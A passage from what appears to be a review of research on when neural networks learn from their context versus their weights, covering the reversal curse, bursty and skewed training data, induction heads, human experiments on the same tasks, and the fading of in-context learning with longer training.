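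The findings conflict more over the weights, which Russin and colleagues compare to a lookup table. Their example is a learner that knows where a blue elephant and a red alligator belong on a grid and has to place a blue alligator. Colour gives one coordinate and the animal gives the other. They argue that in-context learning can combine the two, whereas ordinary training does not. The conflict may come from a difference between the tasks. The blue circle only requires a network to ignore a useless feature, which error correction can achieve by leaving that feature's weight at zero, while the blue alligator requires it to combine two useful features in a way it has never practised.

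### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

A model that extracts a rule from training may still be unable to use what it has learned in new ways. A language model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" often cannot say who directed *A Journey Through Time*, a failure known as the reversal curse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model released in 2024, on invented facts with putting the same facts in its context.

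When sentences about fictional celebrities were in the context, the model almost always matched a description to the right name. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, although guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. In the training set, the names of some other celebrities came after their descriptions, and the model always chose one of those names. It had learned which names tend to complete such sentences and applied that pattern regardless of the description.

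Putting the information in context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on reversed comparisons between things with nonsense names, such as whether glon are less dangerous than femp. It had a large advantage on syllogisms, where fine-tuning did only somewhat better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset of 2,200 short documents about 110 linked categories, using invented words in place of real ones. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone had some success on reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. For example, training documents that include "birds include eagles" may also include "eagles have wings", which links eagles to birds starting from eagles. When the documents stated only a category's parent, neither method did well at inferring what followed.

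The weights could hold the missing conclusions if the training data included them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Fine-tuning on the documents with these additions brought performance close to in-context performance, and in many cases above it. The invented words may have hindered the model in context. All the tests used one model, although other researchers had already documented the reversal curse in several models.

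A second paper, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), proposes a general reason for the gap. Training stores information in the form that the current task requires, and does little to prepare it for a different task. The term comes from experiments in which rats remembered where food was in a maze even if they had not been hungry when they passed it. A network trained to complete "Plato taught..." learns to produce "Aristotle", but nothing in that task requires it to produce "Plato" when given "Aristotle". If the original sentence is in the context, the network can use it for either task. Networks did better on many such problems when the experimenters gave them a retrieval system that always placed the relevant training example in the context. The same account would also fit the partial exposure test. Shape did not help to predict the label in training, so the weights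 were not trained to use it. When the examples are in the context, their shapes are still available to the network and influence its answer.

Changing the training task can overcome the reversal curse, but it may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, to restore sentences in which some words were blanked out. The model then answered 45% of reversed questions about the fictional celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement depended on having to fill in the name, as accuracy fell to zero when the researchers blanked out only other words. Yet half of the celebrity facts appeared in both directions during training, which was ample evidence that such facts can be reversed.

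Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the network's internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. The model seemed to have stored a second entry for each fact. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the entries could still be linked in a nonlinear way.

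Fine-tuning sometimes generalises as well as context, or better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages made of strings of symbols that obey a grammar. The models received the same strings, up to 1,024 of them, either through fine-tuning or in context. The researchers then checked whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to slightly altered, invalid ones. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language used in training. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the grammar was close to the original. In this study, training and testing both involved predicting strings from a grammar. Lampinen and colleagues tested models on reversals, which training had not required, and this may be why context had the advantage there.

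Ghosh and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, whose performance also varied much more with in-context learning than after fine-tuning. Larger models did better in context, and changing the symbols while keeping the grammar could change the result. When the models had only partly learned a language, the two methods tended to give high probability to the same strings. With more examples, both methods became more accurate, but the probabilities they gave to individual strings diverged.

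## How repetition and skew in training data tip the balance

A network that could answer from either its weights or its context often relies mainly on one of them, and its training data strongly influence which. The main evidence comes from experiments with handwritten characters in which Chan, Santoro and colleagues changed one property of the data at a time. Two kinds of repetition, both found in ordinary text, had opposite effects. Networks became better at using the context when a character appeared several times within a sequence, but when a few characters dominated the whole of training, networks memorised the labels of those characters instead.

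### Bursty sequences

The characters come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. All the drawings of one character form a class, and a class's label never changes. A training sequence consists of eight image-label pairs and a query.

In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, because otherwise a network could answer correctly by giving the most common label without looking at the images. In the remaining sequences, every image is drawn at random. With 1,600 equally common classes, only about one random sequence in 200 includes the query's class, so to answer correctly the network must almost always have stored the label in its weights.

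Bursty sequences imitate burstiness, the tendency of an item in natural text to appear several times close together and then not for a long while. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the word "burstiness" as an example, since it appears several times in that paper and not at all in most others.

After training each network, Chan and colleagues gave it the two tests described earlier. The test of in-context learning used new classes with random labels, where chance accuracy is one half. The test of in-weights learning used familiar classes that were missing from the context, where chance accuracy is usually 1 in 1,600. Neither test set the context against the weights, so the results are only indirect evidence of which one a network would follow when the two disagree.

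### Four changes that favour context

Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning, because copying from the context regularly gives the right answer only in those sequences. It also weakened in-weights learning, even though a network can solve a bursty sequence from memory too. A likely reason is that a network that already answers correctly by copying has a low loss, so gradient descent makes only small changes to its weights. With further training, some networks shifted from context towards memory.

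Chan and colleagues then kept 90% of sequences bursty and increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600. In-context learning improved again and in-weights learning declined. With more classes, the network has more labels to learn and sees each class a sixteenth as often, while copying a label from the context works the same way for any number of classes. Seeing each class less often explains only part of the decline, because even after the same number of appearances per class, the network with 1,600 classes had memorised far less than networks with fewer.

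Rotating and mirroring Omniglot's 1,623 characters increased the number of classes to 12,800 and improved in-context learning further. But some characters, such as an O, look the same after rotation or reflection, so identical images appeared under different labels. That alone could have pushed the network towards relying on the context.

Chan and colleagues tested this possibility in a separate experiment by giving each class several labels. For each sequence, they picked one of the class's labels at random and used it throughout. If a class has four labels, a network that relies on memory can be right only a quarter of the time, but the context shows which label applies. More labels per class led to more in-context learning. Words with several meanings are similar, because a word usually keeps one meaning within a document.

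Finally, Chan and colleagues changed how much the images within a class varied. They first used the same image every time a class appeared, then added random noise to it, and then used all 20 people's drawings. More variation increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. This surprised them, because variation also makes it harder to match the query to the context, but it evidently hindered memorising more. The full set of drawings was difficult enough to limit both kinds of learning.

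Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, propose that these results share a cause, which is that a network is more likely to learn to use its context when memorising is hard. They trained networks on 200, 400 and 600 Omniglot classes, too few for in-context learning to develop. They then gave the query's class a wrong label in 20% of sequences. In a bursty sequence, all copies of the class received the same wrong label, so the network could still answer correctly by copying the label from the context, but not by recalling it from memory. In-context learning now appeared even with 200 classes. This supports their explanation, but the wrong labels made the context more useful as well as memory less reliable, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

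### How much skew allows both

In all these experiments, every class was equally common, and no network kept both abilities at a high level. Word frequencies, by contrast, are skewed and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the x-th most common item appears in proportion to 1/x^α. A larger α means a stronger skew. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, these proportions sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,800, or about 10.03, so the most common class makes up 1/10.03, or about 10%, of all appearances.

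Chan and colleagues trained networks at several exponents, again with 90% of sequences bursty. They tested memory separately for the ten most common classes and for the rest.

| Exponent | Share of the commonest class | Share of the ten commonest | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | To use the context, but not to remember labels |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | To use the context and to remember common classes |
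| 2 | 61% | 94% | To remember common classes, with little use of context |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% | To remember fewer of the ten commonest, with little use of context |

At an exponent of 1, about 85 classes account for half of all appearances, and the other 12,715 account for the rest. The network sees the most common classes often enough to memorise them. But 71% of appearances come from outside the top ten, mostly from classes too rare to learn, and the network needs the context to label those. At an exponent of 2, a network that knows ten labels can answer 94% of queries, so it gains little from learning anything else. At 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, and the tenth appears less than once in a thousand draws, which explains why memory for the top ten gets worse.

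Networks did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent. Their accuracy on the memory test stayed at chance for classes outside the top ten, but that score is an average over 12,790 classes, so it could hide some memory for the few dozen classes just below the top ten.

English has an exponent of about 1, which matches the value that best let the network acquire both abilities. Chan and colleagues call this match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may depend on how the network is trained. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that supports the warning in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*. They replaced the images with token embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents its tokens, from three of Meta's Llama models. With an exponent of 1 and 90% bursty sequences, a standard transformer scored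 97% to 99% on the memory test but only 49% to 50% on the in-context test, where chance was 50%.

Even in the original experiment, networks with both abilities did not always use the right one. The in-context test compared only a network's scores for the labels 0 and 1. When Chan and colleagues required the correct label to outscore all the others, the networks trained at an exponent of 1 did noticeably worse, though still better than chance. They often gave a label that was nowhere in the context. A network could therefore match the query to the right example and still give a different label. The test was also demanding because 0 and 1 were the labels of the two most common classes in training, so the network had to set aside the associations it had practised most.

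### The network's design

Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the same sequences. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it cannot look back at an earlier item as a transformer can with attention. The researchers tried two kinds of recurrent network, each with 2 or 12 layers, and trained every version with 15 combinations of settings. None did better than chance on the in-context test, although transformers of similar size succeeded. The recurrent networks were no better at memorising than the transformers, so a greater tendency to rely on memory does not by itself explain their failure.

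A larger comparison showed that recurrent networks can succeed on this task, but rarely do. In *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023), Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained thirteen designs on it, in 1,512 runs. All three kinds of recurrent network again failed on average, but in their best runs all three learned to use the context when at least 90% of sequences were bursty, and one did so at 50%. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to lucky combinations of settings. Recurrent networks also do well on some other tasks. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), a recurrent network improved its predictions over the course of an artificial text as much as a transformer did, even though it lacks the attention needed to form an induction head.

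None of the designs that Lee and colleagues tested learned to use the context without bursty sequences. When half the sequences were bursty, results differed even between two transformers. The one built like Llama 2 strongly favoured the context, but the one built like GPT-2 did not. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the two represent an item's position in the sequence differently, but they did not test that explanation on the Omniglot task.

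A design's ability to use context also does not reliably predict whether it will do so when it could memorise instead. RetNet, an alternative to the transformer, was among the best designs on tasks that could be solved only from the context. But on the Omniglot task, where memorising also worked, it learned to use the context in only 2 of 108 runs.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared "grown" and "looped" transformers with an ordinary 12-layer one on Omniglot, using only bursty sequences. The grown transformer expanded from 4 to 12 layers during training by duplicating existing layers, which then developed separately. The looped one applied the same 4 layers three times in each pass. Both kept more in-context learning than the ordinary transformer and did worse on the memory test. However, the grown transformer's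 scores resembled those of an ordinary 4-layer transformer, so its advantage may have come from starting small.

Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the grown and looped models' predictions improved more from the beginning of a text to the end than the ordinary model's did, partly because both were worse at predicting the first tokens. The grown model overtook the ordinary one after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model, which had fewer parameters, remained slightly worse throughout. On school mathematics problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary one, while the looped model had almost no advantage left.

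It is unclear how depth itself affects the balance. Kapl and colleagues' results imply that an ordinary 4-layer transformer retains more in-context learning than a 12-layer one. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that 12-layer models used context better than 4-layer models and had slightly worse memory. Chen and colleagues measured after 100,000 training steps, while Kapl and colleagues trained for longer and used only bursty sequences. Because in-context learning can fade as training continues, the two groups may have observed different stages of training.

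Chen and colleagues found a clearer effect when they enlarged the part of the network that turns an image into numbers. Increasing it from 64 to 512 dimensions greatly improved memory and almost eliminated in-context learning, even though they reduced its output to 64 numbers before passing it to the transformer. A better description of each image makes its label easier to memorise, so this fits the results on the number of classes and the variation within them.

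Chen and colleagues also looked at how networks represented the query. In networks with good memory, the representations of different characters formed separate clusters, and changing a character's label in the context barely moved them. In networks that used the context well, the label in the context shifted the representation, but the representations of different characters overlapped. They concluded that the two strategies interfere because one representation has to carry both kinds of information. Their evidence is a correlation, which would also appear if the clusters resulted from the strategy a network had learned.

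One test of the idea used a network with two separate parts. One part encodes each image without using the context. The other uses the context to compute a vector for each label in it, replacing the vector stored for that label during training. The network then compares the query with every label's vector, whether computed or stored. It scored 91% on the in-context test and 89% on the memory test, but only when noise was added to its outputs during training. Without noise, it scored 55% on the in-context test and almost 100% on the memory test, because the vectors computed from the context came to add nothing beyond the stored ones. With the most noise, the memory score fell to 73%. Separating the representations made it easier to have both abilities but did not remove the trade-off.

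### Why exact repetition helps

Bratulić and colleagues question whether burstiness is the property of text that leads to in-context learning. When they replaced Omniglot with photographs of objects or textures, bursty sequences no longer produced it. In-context learning appeared when they put exact copies of the query image into the context instead of other images of the same class. On Omniglot, one exact copy was enough. Text is full of exact copies because a word consists of the same tokens each time it appears, whereas two photographs of a dog have no such identical parts.

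One explanation involves the two steps in an induction head. First, each label in the context picks up information about the image before it. Then the query attends to the label whose image it matches. Neither step reduces the loss without the other, so gradient descent has little signal to learn from at the start. An exact copy of the query image in the context makes the matching step almost trivial, so the network can learn the first step and then extend the matching to images that are only similar.

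This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, whose networks used the context less when every image of a class was identical, but the two studies repeated images differently. Chan and colleagues used the same image of a class in every sequence, which made its label easy to memorise as well as to match. Bratulić and colleagues repeated an image only within a sequence and used other images of the class elsewhere, which made matching easy without making the label easy to memorise.

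Exact copies helped less when the network had to tell from recordings of brain activity which movement a person was imagining. Bursty sequences alone gave 33% to 34% accuracy on three new datasets, where chance was 33%. Combining exact copies with wrong labels in some sequences raised accuracy to between 38% and 48%.

A mathematical model by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, shows why repetition speeds up this kind of learning. At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so in a sequence of T tokens the one that matters gets a share of 1/T. The network learns little from a token with such a small influence, and until it learns what to do with that token, it has little reason to attend to it more. If the token appears B times, its starting share rises to B/T. In the model, the time before learning takes off is then roughly proportional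 to:

T·√d / B

Here d is the number of values that describe each token. Doubling the number of copies halves the wait, just as halving the sequence length would. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly suggests that burstiness works by shortening the effective length of the context.

In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, doubling the copies shortened the wait by a little over 40%. Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers to look up a token in a list of pairs and give its partner. Repetition within the list made them learn up to four times as fast, even when the test lists contained no repetition. But with too much repetition, some transformers learned the shortcut of giving the most common partner in the list, which failed on the test. Chan and colleagues had blocked the same shortcut by repeating a second class.

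Asking about some tokens more often than others across training also helped, by a factor of up to two, so this kind of skew does not always work against the context. The network learned where to attend from the common tokens and could then do the same for rare ones. The answer in this task had to come from the list, whereas in the Omniglot task skew also creates a few common labels worth memorising, which can outweigh the benefit.

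### Tests on natural text

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text, selecting passages so that a chosen share contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, such as "New York" appearing twice. Induction heads were stronger when this share was larger. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

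Aoyama and colleagues then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage, as when "New" appears again. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before, as when the second "New" is also followed by "York". They generated text from the statistics of real word pairs, with chosen values for frequency and reliability, and trained 60 models.

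Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse, but only the first combination led to induction heads. They estimated the reliability that a model needs as:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

A reliability of about 20% is enough if half of all tokens have occurred before, but it must be almost 90% if only 1% have. In Chan and colleagues' sequences, a repeated character always had the same label, so reliability was at its maximum and only frequency varied. Their results may therefore overstate the effect of burstiness alone in text, where the word after "the" is different almost every time.

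Zipf's law had a smaller effect. Aoyama and colleagues compared artificial languages in which word frequencies were even, bell-shaped or followed Zipf's law. The distribution made no difference when repetition was very rare or very common. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the language that both followed Zipf's law and had word categories. Aoyama and colleagues did not measure memory, so this result does not contradict the finding that skew lets context and memory coexist.

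Language models also need more than induction heads to learn from examples. Kapl and colleagues compared the effect of disabling induction heads with that of disabling attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. In all three of the models they compared at the largest size, disabling the task heads reduced performance with examples in the prompt more than disabling the induction heads did. Aoyama and colleagues' findings about copying may not apply to these task heads.

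The choice of training examples can also shift the balance in a model that has already learned to use its context. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translating from English into Tamil or Lithuanian. Each training item contained a sentence to translate and, usually, a few translated sentences as examples.

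When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using them. Even when the prompt contained a very similar sentence with its translation, their translations hardly improved and were worse than those of models fine-tuned without examples. When the examples were always the most similar ones available, the models kept using them but translated less well when there was nothing similar. These results parallel those for random and bursty sequences, but in models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

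When Malu and colleagues shuffled the translations in the prompt so that they no longer belonged to the sentences beside them, the models trained on similar examples were also more likely than the others to copy a translation regardless of which sentence it accompanied. If every example in training is relevant, a model never has to learn to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones.

Malu and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of training and added prompts in which one example was likely to be similar and the others were random. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. They used close examples when there were any and otherwise translated about as well as models trained on random examples. Always training on similar examples did not show the same weakness when the models learned to write database queries. That task had so few training examples that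 even the most similar ones were often not very similar, so the training was already mixed.

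## The same training data given to people

Repetition and variety in training data affect people and transformers in much the same way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave 530 people and some small transformers versions of one task, which a learner could solve either by memorising answers or by finding a rule for reading them off the display. Both memorised when a few items dominated training and found the rule when items rarely repeated, but the order of training affected them differently.

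### The ring task

On each trial, a person saw a picture in the middle of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures alternating with seven digits. One picture in the ring was a copy of the central one, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. The experimenters told people that a rule determined every answer, but not what the rule was, and showed them the correct digit after each response. Each picture also kept the same digit throughout training, so people could ignore the ring and memorise each picture's digit.

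Training lasted 150 trials. Four groups of 30 people saw central pictures drawn from Zipf distributions with exponents of 0, 1, 2 and 4. With an exponent of 0, all 150 central pictures were different. With an exponent of 4, there were only three, which appeared 139, 9 and 2 times.

The transformers had two attention layers with one head each. They received the pictures and digits as a sequence of lists of numbers and had the same two ways to find the answer.

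All learners then took the three kinds of test described earlier: a context test with new pictures, a memory test with familiar pictures that had no copy in the ring, and a conflict test. They received no feedback, and chance was 10%.

### Repetition and variety

By the end of training, people averaged 86% correct, with no sign of a difference between the groups. The tests then showed that the groups had learned different things:

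| Learner and training data | Context test | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| People, exponent 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, exponent 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, exponent 0 | about 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, exponent 4 | about 10% | about 100% |

People and transformers both switched from one strategy to the other at an exponent of about 1. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield preregistered their predictions, repeated the experiment with 120 new people, and found the same pattern.

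The memory scores are less informative than they look. The memory test drew its pictures from the same distribution as training, so at an exponent of 4 about 28 of its 30 questions were about one picture. A score of 97.4% therefore shows little more than that people remembered one digit. At an exponent of 0, people had seen each picture only once, so they would probably have scored at chance even if they had been trying to memorise.

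The context test does not have this problem, because its pictures were new to everyone. People in the most skewed group saw the rule apply on 150 trials, yet most never found it. They had little reason to look for it, since pressing the same key every time would have been right on 93% of trials.

Transformers showed the same dependence on the data in a second task, which required them to infer A > C from "A > B" and "B > C". People did not do this task, so the comparison between people and transformers is based only on the ring task.

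### When the ring contradicts memory

On the conflict ("arbitrage") trials, the central picture was familiar and had a copy in the ring, but the digit three steps clockwise was not the one people had learned for it. After uniform training, people followed the ring. The more skewed their training, the more often they answered from memory. Transformers also followed the ring after uniform training, but they answered from memory when the skew exponent was above 1.

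For most learners in this experiment, the conflict test measured which of the two strategies they had acquired, rather than how they resolved a conflict between them. A person who has seen a picture once has almost no memory of it that could conflict with the ring, and a person who never found the rule cannot follow the ring at all. To find out which strategy prevails, researchers need learners who have both.

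### Mixing repetition with variety

At first, only five people (4%) did well on both the context test and the memory test. Among the transformers, 6.7% beat chance on both, but they did so by memorising some pictures and otherwise choosing a digit from the ring at random.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then gave a new group of 50 people 120 shuffled trials, with half of the central pictures drawn from a uniform distribution and half from one with an exponent of 2. The group averaged 65.6% on the context test and 57.4% on the memory test.

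Averages like these do not show that anyone learned both strategies. If half of a group scored 100% on context and 10% on memory, and the other half scored the reverse, the group would average 55% on each test. The researchers therefore calculated an index for each person, where C and M are the proportions of correct answers on the context and memory tests:

double learning index = (C − 0.1)/0.9 × (M − 0.1)/0.9

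A learner who is at chance on either test scores 0, and one who gets 55% on both scores 0.25. The average was 0.27 after mixed training, 0.08 after training at an exponent of 2, and −0.02 after uniform training. Of the 50 people, 17 (34%) did well on both tests, as did about 31 of 50 transformers (62%). The memory test was again easy, because about 61% of its questions were about one picture. "Learning both" here therefore means finding the rule and remembering at least one or two common pictures.

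The need for a mixture appears to contradict the Omniglot experiments, in which Chan and colleagues found a "sweet spot" for both abilities with a plain Zipf distribution and an exponent of 1. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found no single network with both abilities at that exponent. Some of their transformers learned the rule and others memorised, so only the average across networks suggested both. Larger networks, with up to ten layers and four heads per layer, did no better.

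How often pictures repeated in the human experiments suggests why the mixture works better:

| Training data | Trials with the commonest picture | Trials with a picture that appears only once |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Exponent 1 | 17% | 28% |
| Exponent 2 | 61% | 3% |
| Exponent 4 | 93% | 0% |
| Mixed | about 31% | at least 50% |

Compared with a distribution with an exponent of 1, the mixture repeats the most common picture more often and has more pictures that nobody could have memorised. It has fewer pictures that appear often enough to be worth memorising but not often enough to make that easy.

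This does not mean that the original sweet spot was produced by averaging. Chan and colleagues describe both scores as high, and an even split between context specialists and memory specialists would have averaged only 75% on their context test, where chance was 50%, and 50% on memory. Their training data also gave networks more reason to memorise than the ring task did. A tenth of their sequences were random and usually contained no match for the query, so a network had to memorise some labels to do well on them. In the ring task, the copy was always there, so a network that had found the rule gained nothing more from memory.

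The disagreement with *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) is harder to explain. The ring-task transformers were largely based on Reddy's two-layer network, which did acquire both abilities at an exponent of 1, although it remembered only the common classes. The two studies used different numbers of labels and different training algorithms, and nobody has shown which difference is responsible.

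Reddy also obtained both abilities by mixing two kinds of training sequence. Some contained only new items with randomly assigned labels, so a network could solve them only from the context. Others had no match for the query and could be solved only from memory. One explanation Reddy offers is that a network learns the two strategies independently, at different speeds, until it makes no more errors, and then relies mostly on the one it learned faster. If so, when the speeds are nearly equal, a network's random starting weights might determine which strategy it ends up with. This could be why the ring-task transformers split at an exponent of 1.

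### Varied examples first or repeated examples first

A mixture can also come in stages. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave one group of 50 people two blocks of varied trials followed by two blocks of repetitive ones, and gave another group the same blocks in reverse order. Each block had 30 trials.

People who started with varied trials did better on the context test, as the researchers had predicted, and no worse on the memory test. The evidence for the difference is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 5.3, meaning the results were about five times as likely if the order mattered as if it did not. On the double learning index, the Bayes factor was close to 1, so the results don't show whether the order affected how many people learned both strategies.

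Two other groups alternated between varied and repetitive blocks, and neither differed significantly from any other group. Varied-first training therefore has a demonstrated advantage only over repetitive-first training. The difference may come from the harm of early repetition rather than the benefit of early variety, since someone who has spent 60 trials getting most answers right from memory has little reason to start looking for a rule.

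This experiment also gives the best evidence on conflict between memory and context. The two groups did equally well on the memory test, but the group that had started with varied examples followed the ring more often on conflict trials, probably because it understood the rule better. How well a learner can use the context seems to matter as well as how firmly it has stored the answer.

Transformers did not benefit from either order. Those that started with varied data learned to use the context, then lost that ability as they memorised the repetitive data. Those that started with repetitive data memorised it, then forgot it as they learned to use the context. Their double learning index was close to zero at the end of training in both cases. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites earlier learning because it changes the same weights.

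The transformers had far more training than the people, which makes the contrast between them less clear. The standard training run for the transformers was 5,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 640,000 sequences. People had 120 trials in this experiment, so they had only 60 in the second half to overwrite what they had learned in the first. Nobody tested whether people would still use the rule after thousands of repetitive trials.

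### Flexibility and retention

Order also matters within a single task. In a 2016 experiment by Noh and colleagues, people learned categories defined by a simple rule better when they saw all the examples of one category before the next, by about half a standard deviation. When the categories depended on two features at once, people learned better from a shuffled order, by about a third of a standard deviation. Psychologists have often explained such reversals by proposing two learning systems, as the COVIS model does.

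Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced the reversal in a single transformer. They first trained it on 12,000 tasks with simple rules, which taught it to work out a new rule from examples in its context. They then gave it new tasks, with examples in the context, and let its weights continue to change. How much the weights changed depended on how well the context worked:

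- When a simple rule defined the categories and the examples came in groups, the network answered almost perfectly from the context. It made few errors, its weights hardly changed, and it had nothing to forget.
- When both features mattered, the network could not work out the categories from the context. Its errors caused large changes to the weights. If the examples came in groups, learning the second category then overwrote the first, so a shuffled order was better.

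How networks learn explains the shuffled advantage, but the explanation for the grouped advantage is weaker, because the network preferred grouped examples only after its 12,000 practice tasks had presented them that way. Russin and colleagues therefore tested two language models that had learned from ordinary text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models saw where nine of 25 coloured animals belonged on a grid, as with the blue alligator earlier, and had to place the rest. Both did better when the examples in their prompt were grouped. So did people in an earlier experiment by Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, in which 47 of 58 participants generalised correctly after grouped examples and 36 of 60 after shuffled ones.

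If errors drive changes to the weights, a learner that uses its context well should remember less afterwards, because it makes fewer errors. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly preventing their network from attending to some of the examples in its context. The more examples they blocked, the worse the network generalised from the context and the more slowly it learned. But it also made more errors while learning, and remembered more when later tested with no examples in its context.

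Studies of people have found a similar trade-off. When people have to keep more items in mind, they learn more slowly but remember the material better later. Recordings of their brain activity during learning also show stronger signals of prediction error, the gap between what they expected and what happened.

The order effect in the ring task does not fit this account easily. People who started with varied trials should have found the rule earlier, made fewer errors in the repetitive blocks and so remembered less, but their memory scores were no lower. People may store associations even when they make no errors. The test may also have been too easy to reveal a small loss. Most of its questions were about one picture, and people took it straight after training, whereas the retention studies tested people after a delay.

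Russin and colleagues argue that one network with two ways of learning can account for findings that seemed to require two systems. Such a network would also explain why people tend to try rules first, since using the context is faster and the weights change only after errors. Their result shows that these effects don't require separate systems, but it can't show that people lack them. They note that their network is probably more uniform than the brain, where some regions, particularly the prefrontal cortex, contribute more than others to working with rules.

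### Similar behaviour and shared mechanism

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield looked for more direct evidence of how people solved the ring task. They trained 40 more people, half on uniform data and half on data with an exponent of 2. During the tests, they blurred the screen except for a small window that people moved with a mouse. On the context test, people who had trained on uniform data moved the window to the matching picture on 84.5% of trials and to the correct digit on 82.8%. In the other group, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%.

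The transformers that used the context relied on an induction head, which works in two steps similar to those people took. The researchers suggest that people may use a similar mechanism. But people found the picture first and then moved to its digit, while the transformers linked the picture and digit in all seven pairs before searching for a match.

The task itself also accounts for part of the resemblance. Any learner that answers from the ring has to find the matching picture and connect it to a digit, and a person can hardly do this on a blurred screen without looking at both. The mouse movements confirm that people used the rule, but many mechanisms would produce the same movements.

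*Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, takes the findings as support for the idea that in-context learning is human-like, but Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm. Even within language models, similar behaviour can have different causes. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a study by Mahaut and Franzon, who found that models repeat text through one mechanism when the repetition arises naturally and through another when examples in the prompt induce it.

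A shared architecture probably doesn't explain the similarity. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield point out that the brain is more like a recurrent network than a transformer, yet the recurrent networks they trained on the ring task memorised the pictures and never learned to use the rule. A simpler explanation is that any learner capable of both strategies tends to settle on whichever works better on its training data. This would explain why people and transformers respond alike to repetition and variety, while allowing them to differ in how well they keep an old strategy when learning a new one.

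Recurrent networks can resemble people in other tasks. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* compared the two on associations that changed with the context. Depending on how widely their starting weights varied, some networks learned both sets of associations, some learned one context better than the other, and some learned very little, and the human participants varied in the same ways.

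## Why use of context can fade as training continues

A transformer can stop using its context even when its training data stay the same, unlike the ring-task transformers, which lost one strategy when their data changed. In their 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues repeated one of Chan, Santoro and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning rose and then disappeared, even though the networks kept improving at the training task. Researchers call this rise and fall transience.

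### A hundred times more training

Every training sequence was bursty, so a network could always answer by copying and never needed memory. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade, but some of their training sequences contained no match for the query, and a network needs memory to answer those. The networks in this experiment answered the training sequences correctly, and their loss kept falling as they gave the right labels higher probability. Meanwhile, their accuracy on new characters with random labels declined and their memory for the trained labels slowly improved, but the training loss alone didn't reveal either change.

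In the longest runs, each of the 32,000 images came up as the query about 50,000 times, which gave the network many chances to learn its label. The networks could not have been memorising whole sequences. Those runs used 1.6 billion sequences out of about 10²⁷ possible ones, so a sequence would almost never repeat.

A test in which the context contradicts what the network learned in training can reveal the change earlier than the standard test of in-context learning, which uses new characters. In some shorter runs with 12,800 classes, Singh and colleagues swapped two familiar labels in the context. The networks at first followed the context more than half the time, but increasingly gave the labels learned in training. The standard test did not yet show any decline. With 1,600 classes, the networks never followed the context more than half the time.

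Changing the network, the data or the training method affected how quickly in-context learning faded:
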